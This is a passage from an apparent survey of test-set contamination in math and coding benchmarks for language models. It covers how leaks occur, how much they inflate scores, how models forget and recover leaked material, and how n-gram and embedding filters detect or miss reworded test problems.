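The model that writes the problems, often called the teacher, can also leak test problems. GPT-4 was trained on part of the official GSM8K and MATH training sets, and its web data probably included some test problems, so it may reproduce one when asked for something new. To guard against this, Zeng and colleagues searched their synthetic data for long word-for-word matches with the two tests. They removed about 6,000 items that matched the MATH test set and found none that matched GSM8K. They had used no GSM8K seeds, which suggests that the matches came mainly from the seeds and not from problems GPT-4 had memorized. But this is weak evidence, since GPT-4 would be unlikely to reproduce a grade-school problem when asked for a competition problem.

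The clearest case of test problems in model-written data comes from coding. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 exercises written by an earlier OpenAI model, and Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems in it, or 12.8% of the test. One of them asks for a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*. A model could easily come up with that without having seen the test, so a match doesn't prove that the OpenAI model was contaminated, but the effect on a model trained on CodeAlpaca is the same either way.

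Li and colleagues checked their own data for leaks by measuring the trained model's loss on different sets of solutions. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. On GSM8K, the loss was 0.52 for solutions to the test problems, 0.50 for solutions to new problems modelled on the test problems, and 0.33 for rewritten solutions to problems the model had trained on. MATH showed the same pattern, and they concluded that nothing had leaked.

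This is good evidence against large-scale copying of the test, but the check would miss smaller leaks. If 2% of the test had leaked, the average loss would have fallen by less than 0.01. The check also can't detect semantic duplicates, because training on problems similar to the test problems should lower the loss about equally on the test problems and on the new ones modelled on them.

### Reinforcement learning and reward models

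Old competition problems are ideal for reinforcement learning because their answers can be checked, but MATH and the AIME tests are made up of the same kind of problem. Developers often merge several existing collections, so a test problem in any one of them ends up in the final set, much as happened with MathInstruct. Few developers publish their reinforcement learning sets, so there is less evidence of contamination than for fine-tuning. Olmo 3 is one exception, and its published data contained the coding-test duplicates mentioned earlier.

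Leaked questions can be useful for training even without their answers. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* describes a method that trains a model on the test questions themselves. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. Apart from one worked example at the start, the model never sees a correct answer. To check whether the model was memorising the questions, the researchers trained it on half of MATH-500 and compared its scores on the two halves. The scores were almost the same, so the gains seem to come from getting used to this kind of question rather than from having seen particular ones.

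Test problems can also get in through a reward model, which scores solutions written by a second model, either to guide that model's training or to pick the best of several answers. OpenAI's published step-by-step labels are a natural choice for training one, and they include solutions to the 4,500 reassigned MATH test problems. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on these labels and uses it to choose among 64 answers to each problem in the full MATH test. Even if the model writing the answers was never trained on the test, the final score benefits from the reward model's training on labelled solutions to 90% of the problems.

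### Practising the type of task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test to shape training, short of including the test problems themselves. To measure its effect, they evaluated 56 base models, meaning models without separate fine-tuning, and compared those from before and after November 2023. They fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

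Here *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. On GSM8K, that advantage was 19 points.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same 600,000 or so math examples, and the newer models' advantage almost disappeared. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material. As a further check, the researchers took only older models and fine-tuned a copy of each. This created a similar gap between the copies and the originals, and fine-tuning both groups closed it.

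For GSM8K, however, the experiment doesn't fully separate practice from leakage. The 600,000 examples included MetaMathQA, whose items derive partly from GSM8K's training problems and probably include semantic duplicates of test problems. Fine-tuning every model on these examples therefore evens out exposure to the duplicates as well as familiarity with the task. The best evidence that practice alone can matter comes from two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no unusual advantage on these until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, a pattern that memorising the questions can't easily explain.

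The correction also depends on the fine-tuning data. *Test-time RL alignment* fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points depending on the source. Giving every model the same practice makes a comparison fairer, but the choice of practice material could still favour some models.

Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. Nwadike and colleagues use "task contamination" when a benchmark's training examples appear in pretraining data, and treat leaked test problems as a more severe case, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't count training on such examples as contamination. Either way, a GSM8K score after 960,000 practice problems is weaker evidence of a model's general mathematical ability than the same score without that practice.

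### Choosing by test score

Information about a test can also reach a model through the developer's decisions. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same test set as a separate way this can happen, since the developer learns something about the test from each new score, even if no test problem enters the training data.

For Skywork-Math, Zeng and colleagues compared three methods of generating data, and a mixture of all three, in trials with 60,000 items. They chose the mixture because it scored highest on GSM8K and MATH, the same benchmarks on which they reported their final results. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 also chose their pretraining data mix through extensive trials on benchmarks.

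Part of the resulting gain is luck. If a developer saves 20 equally good checkpoints that each solve about half of MATH, the best score will on average exceed their true ability by up to about 1.3 points on the full test and 4 points on MATH-500. The real figures should be lower, because checkpoints from the same training run tend to solve the same problems. Selection can also bring real improvement on the kinds of problem in the test, perhaps at the expense of other kinds. Developers could avoid most of the bias by setting aside some training problems for these decisions and using the test set only once, at the end.

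### Accident or intent?

Most of the documented leaks look accidental. Yang and colleagues describe contamination through model-written data as unintentional, and Zeng and colleagues found the matches in their own data, removed them and reported them. Qwen-1.8B could complete 0.5% of the test problems in MATH and 0.9% of the training problems. These fairly similar rates are also what we'd expect if the leak came from web pages that carry the whole of MATH. Someone trying to cheat on the test would have had no reason to include the training problems in similar proportion.

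Intent is very hard to prove, because a test problem in the training data looks the same whether a crawler or an employee put it there. Xu and colleagues stress that their measure of leakage "does not imply cheating". Deliberate contamination would also be easy to hide. Yang and colleagues wrote a short program that keeps rewording a test problem until a standard filter no longer detects it, and the result looks like ordinary synthetic data. Contamination can also fall between accident and fraud, when a developer suspects that a dataset contains test problems but doesn't look very hard for them, since removing them could only lower the score.

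## How much does leaked test material raise a score?

Leaked test problems can raise a model's score by anywhere from zero to more than 60 points. Fine-tuning on the whole test at the end of training can lift a weak model to GPT-4's level. A few copies early in a long pretraining run may make no measurable difference at first, but a gain of two to four points can appear after later fine-tuning. Gains of that size matter because some of the open models beat GPT-4 by less.

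### From leaked share to extra points

The score gap is *c*(*m* − *a*), where *c* is the leaked share of the test, *m* is the model's score on leaked problems, and *a* is its score on new ones. If a fifth of the test leaked, and the model solves 95% of the leaked problems and 45% of new ones, the gap is 0.2 × (95 − 45) = 10 points, and the reported score is 55% instead of 45%.

The fine-tuning set MathInstruct contains reworded versions of 15.4% of the MATH test. If a model trained on it scored 95% on those problems and 45% on new ones, the overlap would add 7.7 points to its MATH score. For comparison, WizardMath 70B led GPT-4-0314 by 6.0 points.

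The 95% figure for *m* is an assumption, and *m* is harder to estimate than *c*. Anyone with access to the training data can estimate *c*, but a model can train on a problem and still fail to solve it. Most of the research on this question is about *m*.

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, ran an experiment that lets us work *m* out. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions and 660 problems from GSM8K's training set, then trained it further with 660 problems from the test set, making five passes over the data each time. The model's average score on the full test rose from about 22% to 54%. Half of the test had leaked, so a gain of 32 points implies that *m* was about 65 points higher than *a*, or roughly 87%. (This assumes that the score on the other half stayed the same.)

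### Training on the whole test

The most dramatic result comes from Yang and colleagues, who in 2023 had a language model reword every problem in the GSM8K test and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the reworded problems. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on the original test rose from 28.7% to 95.3%, above the 92.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.6% to 86.7%. When they trained on the exact test problems instead, both models scored 100%.

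Leaked test material can raise a score even when it isn't word for word, though some kinds of rewriting can weaken the effect. On the coding test HumanEval, training on reworded Python solutions raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 36.0% to 81.1%, while training on the same solutions translated into C raised it only to 48.2%.

Little of the gain on GSM8K can be real progress in mathematics, since Hou and colleagues' version of Llama 2 7B scored only about 22% after training on 660 legitimate problems. But Yang and colleagues didn't report how their retrained models did on new problems, so we can't say exactly how much of the gain came from memorization. They also tested the original models with five worked examples in the prompt and the retrained ones with none, which makes the size of the gain slightly uncertain.

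We can learn very little from the experiment about how much real leaks matter, because the leaked share was 100% and the model trained on the test problems last. Yang and colleagues made 16 passes over the data in a similar experiment on MMLU, but they don't give the number of passes for GSM8K. With the same *m* and *a*, a leak of 5% of the test would have added 3.3 points instead of 66.6.

### Copies of MATH in pretraining

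Schaeffer and colleagues studied leaks in pretraining, where test problems are mixed with much other text. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web pages, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set with its solutions. The copies replaced web text, so models of the same size trained on the same amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter.

Accuracy stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies, then jumped to nearly 100% at around 100 copies. Models this small otherwise solve almost no MATH problems, so nearly all of that score came from the leak. But 100 copies is a very large amount of leaked material. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's.

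The models' loss on the test responded much sooner. For each number of copies *R*, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula

*L*(*C*, *R*) = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) · *C*^(−*α*(*R*)).

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the computation used in pretraining. The second term shrinks as computation grows, at a rate set by *α*, and *C*₀ sets its size. *E* is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. The fitted floor was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316 copies. Roughly speaking, a model with a loss of 3.594 gives the correct next token a probability of 3%, and one with a loss of 0.0347 gives it 97%.

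With one copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models got below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, if the formula holds for much larger models, a single copy can help a model more than infinite computation on clean data.

This is less alarming than it sounds. The floor of 3.594 comes from very small models trained on general web text. *LLEMMA* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a paper about an open-weight math model, reports a perplexity of 1.48 on MATH's training set, or a loss of about 0.39, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. The two losses aren't strictly comparable, and some MATH problems had probably leaked into that model's data as well, but it's hard to believe that 3.594 is a limit for clean data in general. More importantly, developers report accuracy, which one copy barely improved.

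To find out whether the contaminated models had learned any mathematics, Schaeffer and colleagues tested them on problems with either the wording or the numbers changed. Scores on both kinds were between 0% and 0.04%, even with 316 copies of the original problems in the training data. The gains therefore came from memorised text. However, the clean models also scored about zero, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen in a model that already knows some mathematics.

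### What weakens the memory

Training on more new text weakened the effect of leaked test material. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times the usual amount of data, all of it fresh. This lowered test loss for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones.

Fine-tuning on MATH's official training set had similarly mixed effects, lowering the test loss of models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raising it for those trained on more. The heavily contaminated models seemed to learn from the training problems, since their loss on renumbered problems usually fell. But they also forgot the test solutions, which raised their test loss by more than the learning lowered it.

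Randomness in the model's answers, which developers control with a setting called temperature, also reduces the gain. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, and higher values make other tokens more probable. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then dropped quickly. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of models that had seen 1,000 copies of the test by a factor of up to 40.

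Long solutions are harder to recite because a single wrong token can throw the model off. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token one only 2% of the time. In practice, the chance of an error changes as the solution goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token *t* is roughly *E* + *At*^(−*α*), with new values of *E*, *A* and *α* for each model. The probability of reproducing a solution of *T* tokens is then about

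exp(−*E*(*T* − 1) − *A*(*T*^(1−*α*) − 1)/(1 − *α*)).

If *E* is well above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is less than 1, it falls more slowly but still approaches zero. Heavy contamination can raise *α* above 1. The probability then levels off, and the model can recite even very long solutions.

Most developers test at temperature zero, so anything the model has memorised raises their reported scores by the full amount. GSM8K may also be easier to memorise than MATH because its solutions are generally shorter.

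### Why rewording mattered in one study and not the other

The two studies seem to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found that training on reworded problems raised the score on the originals by 67 points, while Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on the originals did not raise the score on reworded problems.

Model size is probably the main reason. A model needs to understand a problem fairly well to recognise it in different words and recall the right answer. Yang and colleagues' larger Llama 2 model could often do this. It had nearly 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in the other study, and it could already solve more than a quarter of GSM8K. The other study's model, with 344 million parameters, solved almost no MATH problems, so it had little chance of doing the same.

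The models' exposure to the test also differed. Llama 2 trained on the reworded test at the very end of its training, while the small models trained on billions of tokens of web text with the test scattered among them. The two studies examined transfer in opposite directions and on different tests.

Hou and colleagues' results support the explanation based on size. They repeated their experiment with reworded versions of the 660 leaked problems and tested the model on the originals. For Llama 2 7B, the exact leak changed a problem's chance of being solved by an average of 33 percentage points, and the reworded leak changed it by 25. (These averages give equal weight to problems that are easy and hard for the clean model.) For Pythia 12B, the figures were 21 and 19. So a model of moderate size gets most of the benefit of an exact leak from a reworded one, even with only five passes over the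 data.

### How quickly models forget

A leak raises a score less if the model then trains on enough other text. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on data containing 4 to 144 copies of questions from seven multiple-choice tests. They kept 10,000 similar questions out of the data for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that popularised it.

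| Parameters | New questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of a multiple-choice test in the training data raised the two larger models' scores by about 16 points, while ten copies of MATH had almost no effect in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. The test format probably explains much of this difference. A faint memory of a multiple-choice question can be enough for a model to pick the right option, but on MATH it has to write out a whole solution.

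Bordt and colleagues then trained their smallest model for much longer, with all the leaked questions near the beginning. The gain remained after a further 20 tokens per parameter of clean text but had disappeared after 100, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found a lot of forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training. The team suspected that some of the differences it measured came from uneven groups of questions rather than contamination.

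Larger models also forget leaked test material as training continues. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model, and trained it on four copies of four tests, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. They then resumed its normal training, and 87% of the gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

Many recent models train on more than ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, so they have probably forgotten most of what leaked early in pretraining. But copies spread evenly through training had more effect than copies bunched at the beginning or the end. Forgetting was also incomplete when Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text.

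Fine-tuning is the main exception for open math models. Most of the documented leaks of MATH problems are in fine-tuning sets such as MathInstruct. Models train on these sets near the end of training, often several times, with little or no new text afterwards to make them forget the problems.

### Forgotten leaks can come back

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that a leak can still matter after its effect seems to have disappeared. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. One version of each model trained on clean data, and the other trained on data with five copies of the GSM8K test set mixed into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores rose at first, then fell back to about the level of the clean models.

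The researchers then trained both versions further on GSM8K's official training set, which contains no test problems. The contaminated models again scored higher, usually by 2 to 4 points. This happened with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a coding test showed the same pattern. The leaked problems had evidently affected the models in a way that the ordinary score didn't show.

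The evidence for any single model is weak. With 1,319 problems, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 1.9 points if we treat them as independent, so a 2-point lead could easily be chance. Each model also came from a single training run. The overall pattern is more convincing because it appeared in nearly every comparison. Kocyigit and Yildirim treat the original models as clean, but if Qwen2.5 had already seen the GSM8K test, as some researchers suspect, five more copies would have added less than usual, so the measured effect may be too small.

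The researchers also tested the models on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had a lead on GSM8K but almost none on GSM-Plus, so the leak had inflated the score without improving the model. After reinforcement learning, they had a small lead on GSM-Plus as well. The models had apparently learned something useful from some of the leaked material, though the researchers suspect that it helped because they had formatted the leaked problems exactly like the test.

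### A leak with no visible gain

These researchers all planted the leaks themselves. Azerbayev and colleagues looked for accidental leaks in the training data for their model Llemma, 55 billion tokens of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code. They searched for runs of 30 consecutive tokens shared with test problems and found matches for about 7% of the problems in MATH and only two in GSM8K.

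Of 100 matches inspected by hand, 50 had the correct answer on the web page, nearly always with a different solution from the official one. Another 41 pages had no solution, and the remaining nine had a wrong or missing answer.

They then compared the larger Llemma model's accuracy on problems with and without a match.

| MATH level | Problems with a match | Accuracy with a match | Accuracy without |
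|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 11 | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 28 | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 56 | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 94 | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 181 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

These figures imply that the model solved 60 of the 370 matched problems, which is about what its accuracy on unmatched problems of the same level would predict. The margin of error is roughly 13 problems, or 0.3 points on the full test, so the leak that the search found can't have raised the score by much more than that.

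This is the best evidence that a real leak in pretraining data can be harmless, but it has limits. A search for matching text misses reworded problems, so some of the "unmatched" problems may have leaked too, which would hide part of the effect. The larger Llemma model trained on only 50 billion tokens, so each page probably appeared in its training just once or twice. Azerbayev and colleagues also tested it before any fine-tuning for MATH, and in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment the gain stayed hidden until that step.

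### Correcting a score afterwards

*DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate what a model would have scored without leaked test material. A short set of prompts checks how familiar the model is with a test at four levels, from its general topic up to the problems with their answers. A person marks the responses, and a set of rules combines the marks into a "DCR factor" between 0 and 1. The adjusted score is the original score multiplied by one minus the factor. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.5% on GSM8K and had a factor of 0.361, so its adjusted score was 59.5 × 0.639 = 38.0%.

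The multiplication is hard to justify, even if we assume that the factor measures the leaked share *c* perfectly, which it isn't designed to do. The reported score is (1 − *c*)*a* + *cm*. Multiplying this by 1 − *c* gives the true score *a* only if

*m* = *a*(2 − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

and the right-hand side is always at least 2*a*. The model would have to solve leaked problems at least twice as often as new ones. That's impossible if it can solve more than half of new problems, so the method always marks strong models down too far. If a model solves 90% of new problems and has memorised a leaked fifth of the test, its reported score is 92%, and the "corrected" one is 74%.

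Qwen2.5-7B's true score, the share of new problems it can solve, could be anywhere from about 37% to 59.5%. The low figure assumes that 36.1% of the test leaked and the model memorised all of it, while the high figure assumes that the leak didn't help. The adjusted score of 38.0% is close to the low figure.

The results for other sizes of Qwen2.5 also look wrong.

| Qwen2.5 model | GSM8K score | DCR factor | Adjusted score |
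|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 37.5% | 0.222 | 29.1% |
| 7B | 59.5% | 0.361 | 38.0% |
| 14B | 61.9% | 0.480 | 32.2% |
| 72B | 64.3% | 0.659 | 21.9% |

The 72-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to be worse at arithmetic than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the method cuts Qwen2.5-7B's score from 94.6% to 30.7%, well below the 50% it would get by guessing.

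Xu, Yan and colleagues report an average error of under 3 points on GSM8K, but for most models they measured it against the original model's adjusted score, because the true score is unknown. InstructLM-1.3B is a better check because it showed no sign of contamination at the start, when it scored 4.9%. After training on test problems with their answers, it scored 12.1%. The method adjusted this to 8.9%, removing less than half of the inflation. Xu, Yan and colleagues say the adjusted score is not meant to be the model's exact performance without contamination. The factor may still be useful as a warning sign.

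Other methods are designed to suppress memorised answers while the model generates its response. Hou and colleagues tested several on their contaminated version of Llama 2 7B, which they could compare with a clean version. One of them, LNE-blocking, uses the model's uncertainty to estimate how contaminated each problem is, then steers the model away from the memorised answer. This reduced the gap between the two versions' average scores from 31.9 points to 2.4.

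Much of that success came from errors cancelling out. The model still did too well on some problems, which added 10.4 points to its average score, and did worse than the clean version on others, which took away 8.4. The method cut the average error per problem from 38 points to 19, a much smaller improvement than the 2.4-point gap suggests. Hou and colleagues' own method, RailCap, had a lower error per problem, at 16 points, but left a larger gap in the average score, at about 8.

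If the errors cancel, they might not matter to someone who only wants to compare two models' overall scores. But they may not cancel for another model, and checking requires a version of that model trained without the leaked problems. If the training data is public, it is safer to find those problems and score the model on the rest of the test.

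## How is training data decontaminated, and what gets through?

Most developers decontaminate by searching their training data for runs of words, usually 10 or 13 words long, that also appear in a test, and deleting the matches. This finds word-for-word copies but misses many reworded ones, and it sometimes flags unrelated problems that share a stock phrase. Methods that compare meaning are more accurate but take more computation, and few developers report using them. The best evidence on what gets through is Olmo 3's published training data, which still contained thousands of equivalents of test problems after its developers had filtered it.

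### Matching runs of words

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. An n-gram filter lists every n-gram in the test and removes training text that contains any of them. OpenAI described an early version in its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and Shao and colleagues used a shorter n-gram for DeepSeekMath. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* and *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, published in the same month of 2024, use different rules. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a filter that combines n-grams of two lengths.

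| Model | What counts as a match | What the developers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | A shared 13-gram | Cut it out, with a 200-character window around it |
| GPT-4 | Any of three 50-character strings drawn from the test problem | Report the share of test problems that match |
| DeepSeekMath | A shared 10-gram, or the whole text if a test item has only 3 to 9 words | Remove the matching web text |
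| Qwen2.5-Coder | A shared 10-gram | Remove the training item |
| Qwen2.5-Math | A shared 13-gram, if the two texts also have enough words in common overall | Remove the training item |
| Phi-4 | A shared 13-gram or 7-gram, apart from listed stock phrases | Remove the training item |

The filter for Alibaba's coding model would remove a training item that shares 11 consecutive words with a MATH problem, but the filter for its math model would keep it.

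The extra condition for Qwen2.5-Math uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), on an earlier family of models, gives a formula. The developers remove a training text *t* if, for some test text *e*,

|LCS(*t*, *e*)| ≥ 13 and |LCS(*t*, *e*)| ≥ 0.6 × min(|*t*|, |*e*|),

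where the bars stand for length in tokens. The purpose is to spare texts that share only a common equation or piece of code. (The Qwen2.5-Math developers write that the condition reduces false negatives, but an extra condition can only reduce false positives.)

### The problem of Janet's ducks

GSM8K's problem about Janet's ducks shows how easily a reworded copy can pass. Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the problem, with these results:

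| Original | Rewording | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| "lay 16 eggs per day" | "produce 16 eggs each day" | 2 words |
| "eats three for breakfast every morning" | "consumes three of them for her morning meal" | 1 word |
| "bakes muffins for her friends every day with four" | "uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily" | 4 words |
| "for $2 per fresh duck egg" | "for $2 per egg" | 3 words |
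| "make every day at the farmers' market" | "earns at the farmers' market" | 4 words |

The two versions never share more than four words in a row, so neither a 10-gram rule nor Phi-4's 7-gram rule matches them. OpenAI's 50-character rule also misses the copy, because the longest string the versions share after spaces and symbols are removed, "muffinsforherfriends", has only 20 characters.

The copy comes much closer to meeting the common-subsequence test. It shares 30 words in the same order with the 52-word original, or 58%, just short of Qwen's 60% threshold. Counting tokens instead of words might put it over. But the Qwen2.5-Math rule also requires a 13-gram match, which the copy lacks, so it would get through the filter either way.

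Yang and colleagues kept only rewordings that a filter missed, so the filter may well catch others. But training on rewordings that get through can raise scores a lot, as the experiment with Llama 2 and a reworded GSM8K showed.

### False alarms

Matching shorter runs of words would catch more reworded problems. But to catch the reworded problem about Janet's ducks, a developer would have to match 4-grams, which would also delete every page containing the phrase "at the farmers' market".

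Even 10-grams produce false alarms. Yang and colleagues give the example of two abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. One is about groups whose order is the square of a prime, and the other is about groups of order 42. Each asks whether two statements are true and offers the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". Including their letters, the options form a run of 12 identical words, so a 10-gram filter treats two different problems as copies. Microsoft put this sequence on Phi-4's list of phrases to ignore.

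Judging by the scores Yang and colleagues report, a 10-gram filter often flags pairs of different questions as matches in some subjects. They tested it on 100 pairs of identical questions and 100 random pairs. If the filter caught all the identical pairs, as it should, it must also have flagged about 16 of the random pairs in abstract algebra and 45 in US history.

Such mistakes do little harm when a developer is cleaning a training set, since each one removes only some training text. They do more harm when someone wants to know how much of a test has leaked. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large datasets, therefore grades the overlap. It checks 50-character strings starting at each word of a test item and calculates the share that appear somewhere in the data. The item counts as clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% and dirty from 80%, so a long question still counts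 as clean if it shares only one stock phrase with the data.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) extends this idea to near-matches. It looks for 10-token strings similar to those in the test. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 test problems, and the softer search flagged 36 more. The researchers checked those 36 by hand, because a near-match can be a reworded copy, a shared template or a false alarm. So few additions could mean that light rewording is rare in that data, or that a search over ten tokens at a time misses heavier rewording.

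### Comparing meaning

Another approach is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for embeddings *u* and *v* is

*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors representing two texts point in the same direction. The developer picks a threshold and removes any training item whose similarity to a test problem exceeds it.

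The threshold is hard to choose. In Yang and colleagues' trials, a threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded questions in sociology. A threshold of 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions, because questions on the same subject tend to be similar. GSM8K probably has this problem too, since many of its questions are about buying, selling and sharing things.

Yang and colleagues therefore use embeddings only to make a shortlist. For each test problem, their program retrieves the *k* most similar training items. It then shows each pair to a strong model, such as GPT-4, and asks whether one is a rewording of the other. With *k* = 1, checking MathInstruct's 262,000 items against the MATH test would take 5,000 judgments, compared with the 1.3 billion needed to check every possible pair.

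They measured each method on 200 pairs of questions, half of them a question with its copy and half random. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged pairs that really are copies, with recall *R*, the share of copies that the method flags:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The MMLU columns give the range over three subjects.

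| Method | MMLU, exact copies | MMLU, reworded | MMLU, translated into Chinese | HumanEval, reworded Python | HumanEval, translated into C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0.816–1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings (English model) | 0.980–0.995 | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 | 0.938 | 0.774 |
| Embeddings (multilingual model) | 0.939–1 | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 | not tested | not tested |
| Shortlist and judge | 1 | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

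The zeros for 10-gram overlap make it look weaker than it is, because the program that made the copies rejected any that a filter could detect. The comparison between embeddings and the judge is more informative. Embeddings did slightly better than the judge on reworded algebra and sociology but failed badly elsewhere, while the judge's score never fell below 0.94.

The judge would probably be less accurate on real math data. Yang and colleagues didn't measure its accuracy on GSM8K or MATH. Two random questions are easy to tell apart, but the hard cases in a set like MetaMathQA are problems that have the same story but ask for a different answer, or that use the same method in a different story.

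The method has found copies that developers missed. The developers of StarCoder, an open coding model, had removed files containing HumanEval solutions or descriptions from its training data. But Yang, Chiang and colleagues report in a blog post about their tool that a 2.4-gigabyte sample of the data still contained reworded versions of 26 of the test's 164 problems.

### What was left in Olmo 3

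Spiesberger and colleagues used a similar two-step search on Olmo 3, whose developers had already decontaminated its data by standard methods. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, about 260 gigabytes in total. Embedding this data took two days on eight high-end GPUs, and they didn't have the resources to cover the rest of the pretraining data.

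They searched for semantic duplicates of problems in two coding tests, MBPP (beginners' Python exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems). One language model checked up to 100 close matches per problem from each of five datasets, and a stronger model reviewed the pairs the first one flagged. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that match (*k* = 1) would have missed most of the affected problems.

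The researchers then ran standard filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the percentage that each one removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All methods tried, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

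No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, which may have removed many of the copies that were easiest to detect, so such filters may catch a larger share of all leaked problems.

The result also depends on the broad definition of a duplicate. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two items state different problems that the same algorithm solves. Near-verbatim copies and paraphrases in the same language make up only 25% of the CodeForces pairs and 22% of the MBPP sample. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its "duplicate" is an ordinary function that does so in another programming language. It would be hard to assemble a large collection of code without including such a function. No n-gram rule could be expected to remove it, and some developers wouldn't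 want it removed.

The same team also found that at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data word for word. Any of the n-gram rules above should have caught them, so presumably nobody had checked that dataset against ZebraLogic. Olmo 3's reported ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the increase. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

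### Do the leftover duplicates raise scores?

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on duplicates of half the problems in a test and measured their scores on both halves. The clearest result came from the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning test. Olmo 3 scored 66% before the training and between 86% and 88% on both halves afterwards, whether it had trained on exact copies or on new stories built from the same clues. Training on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates made almost no difference.

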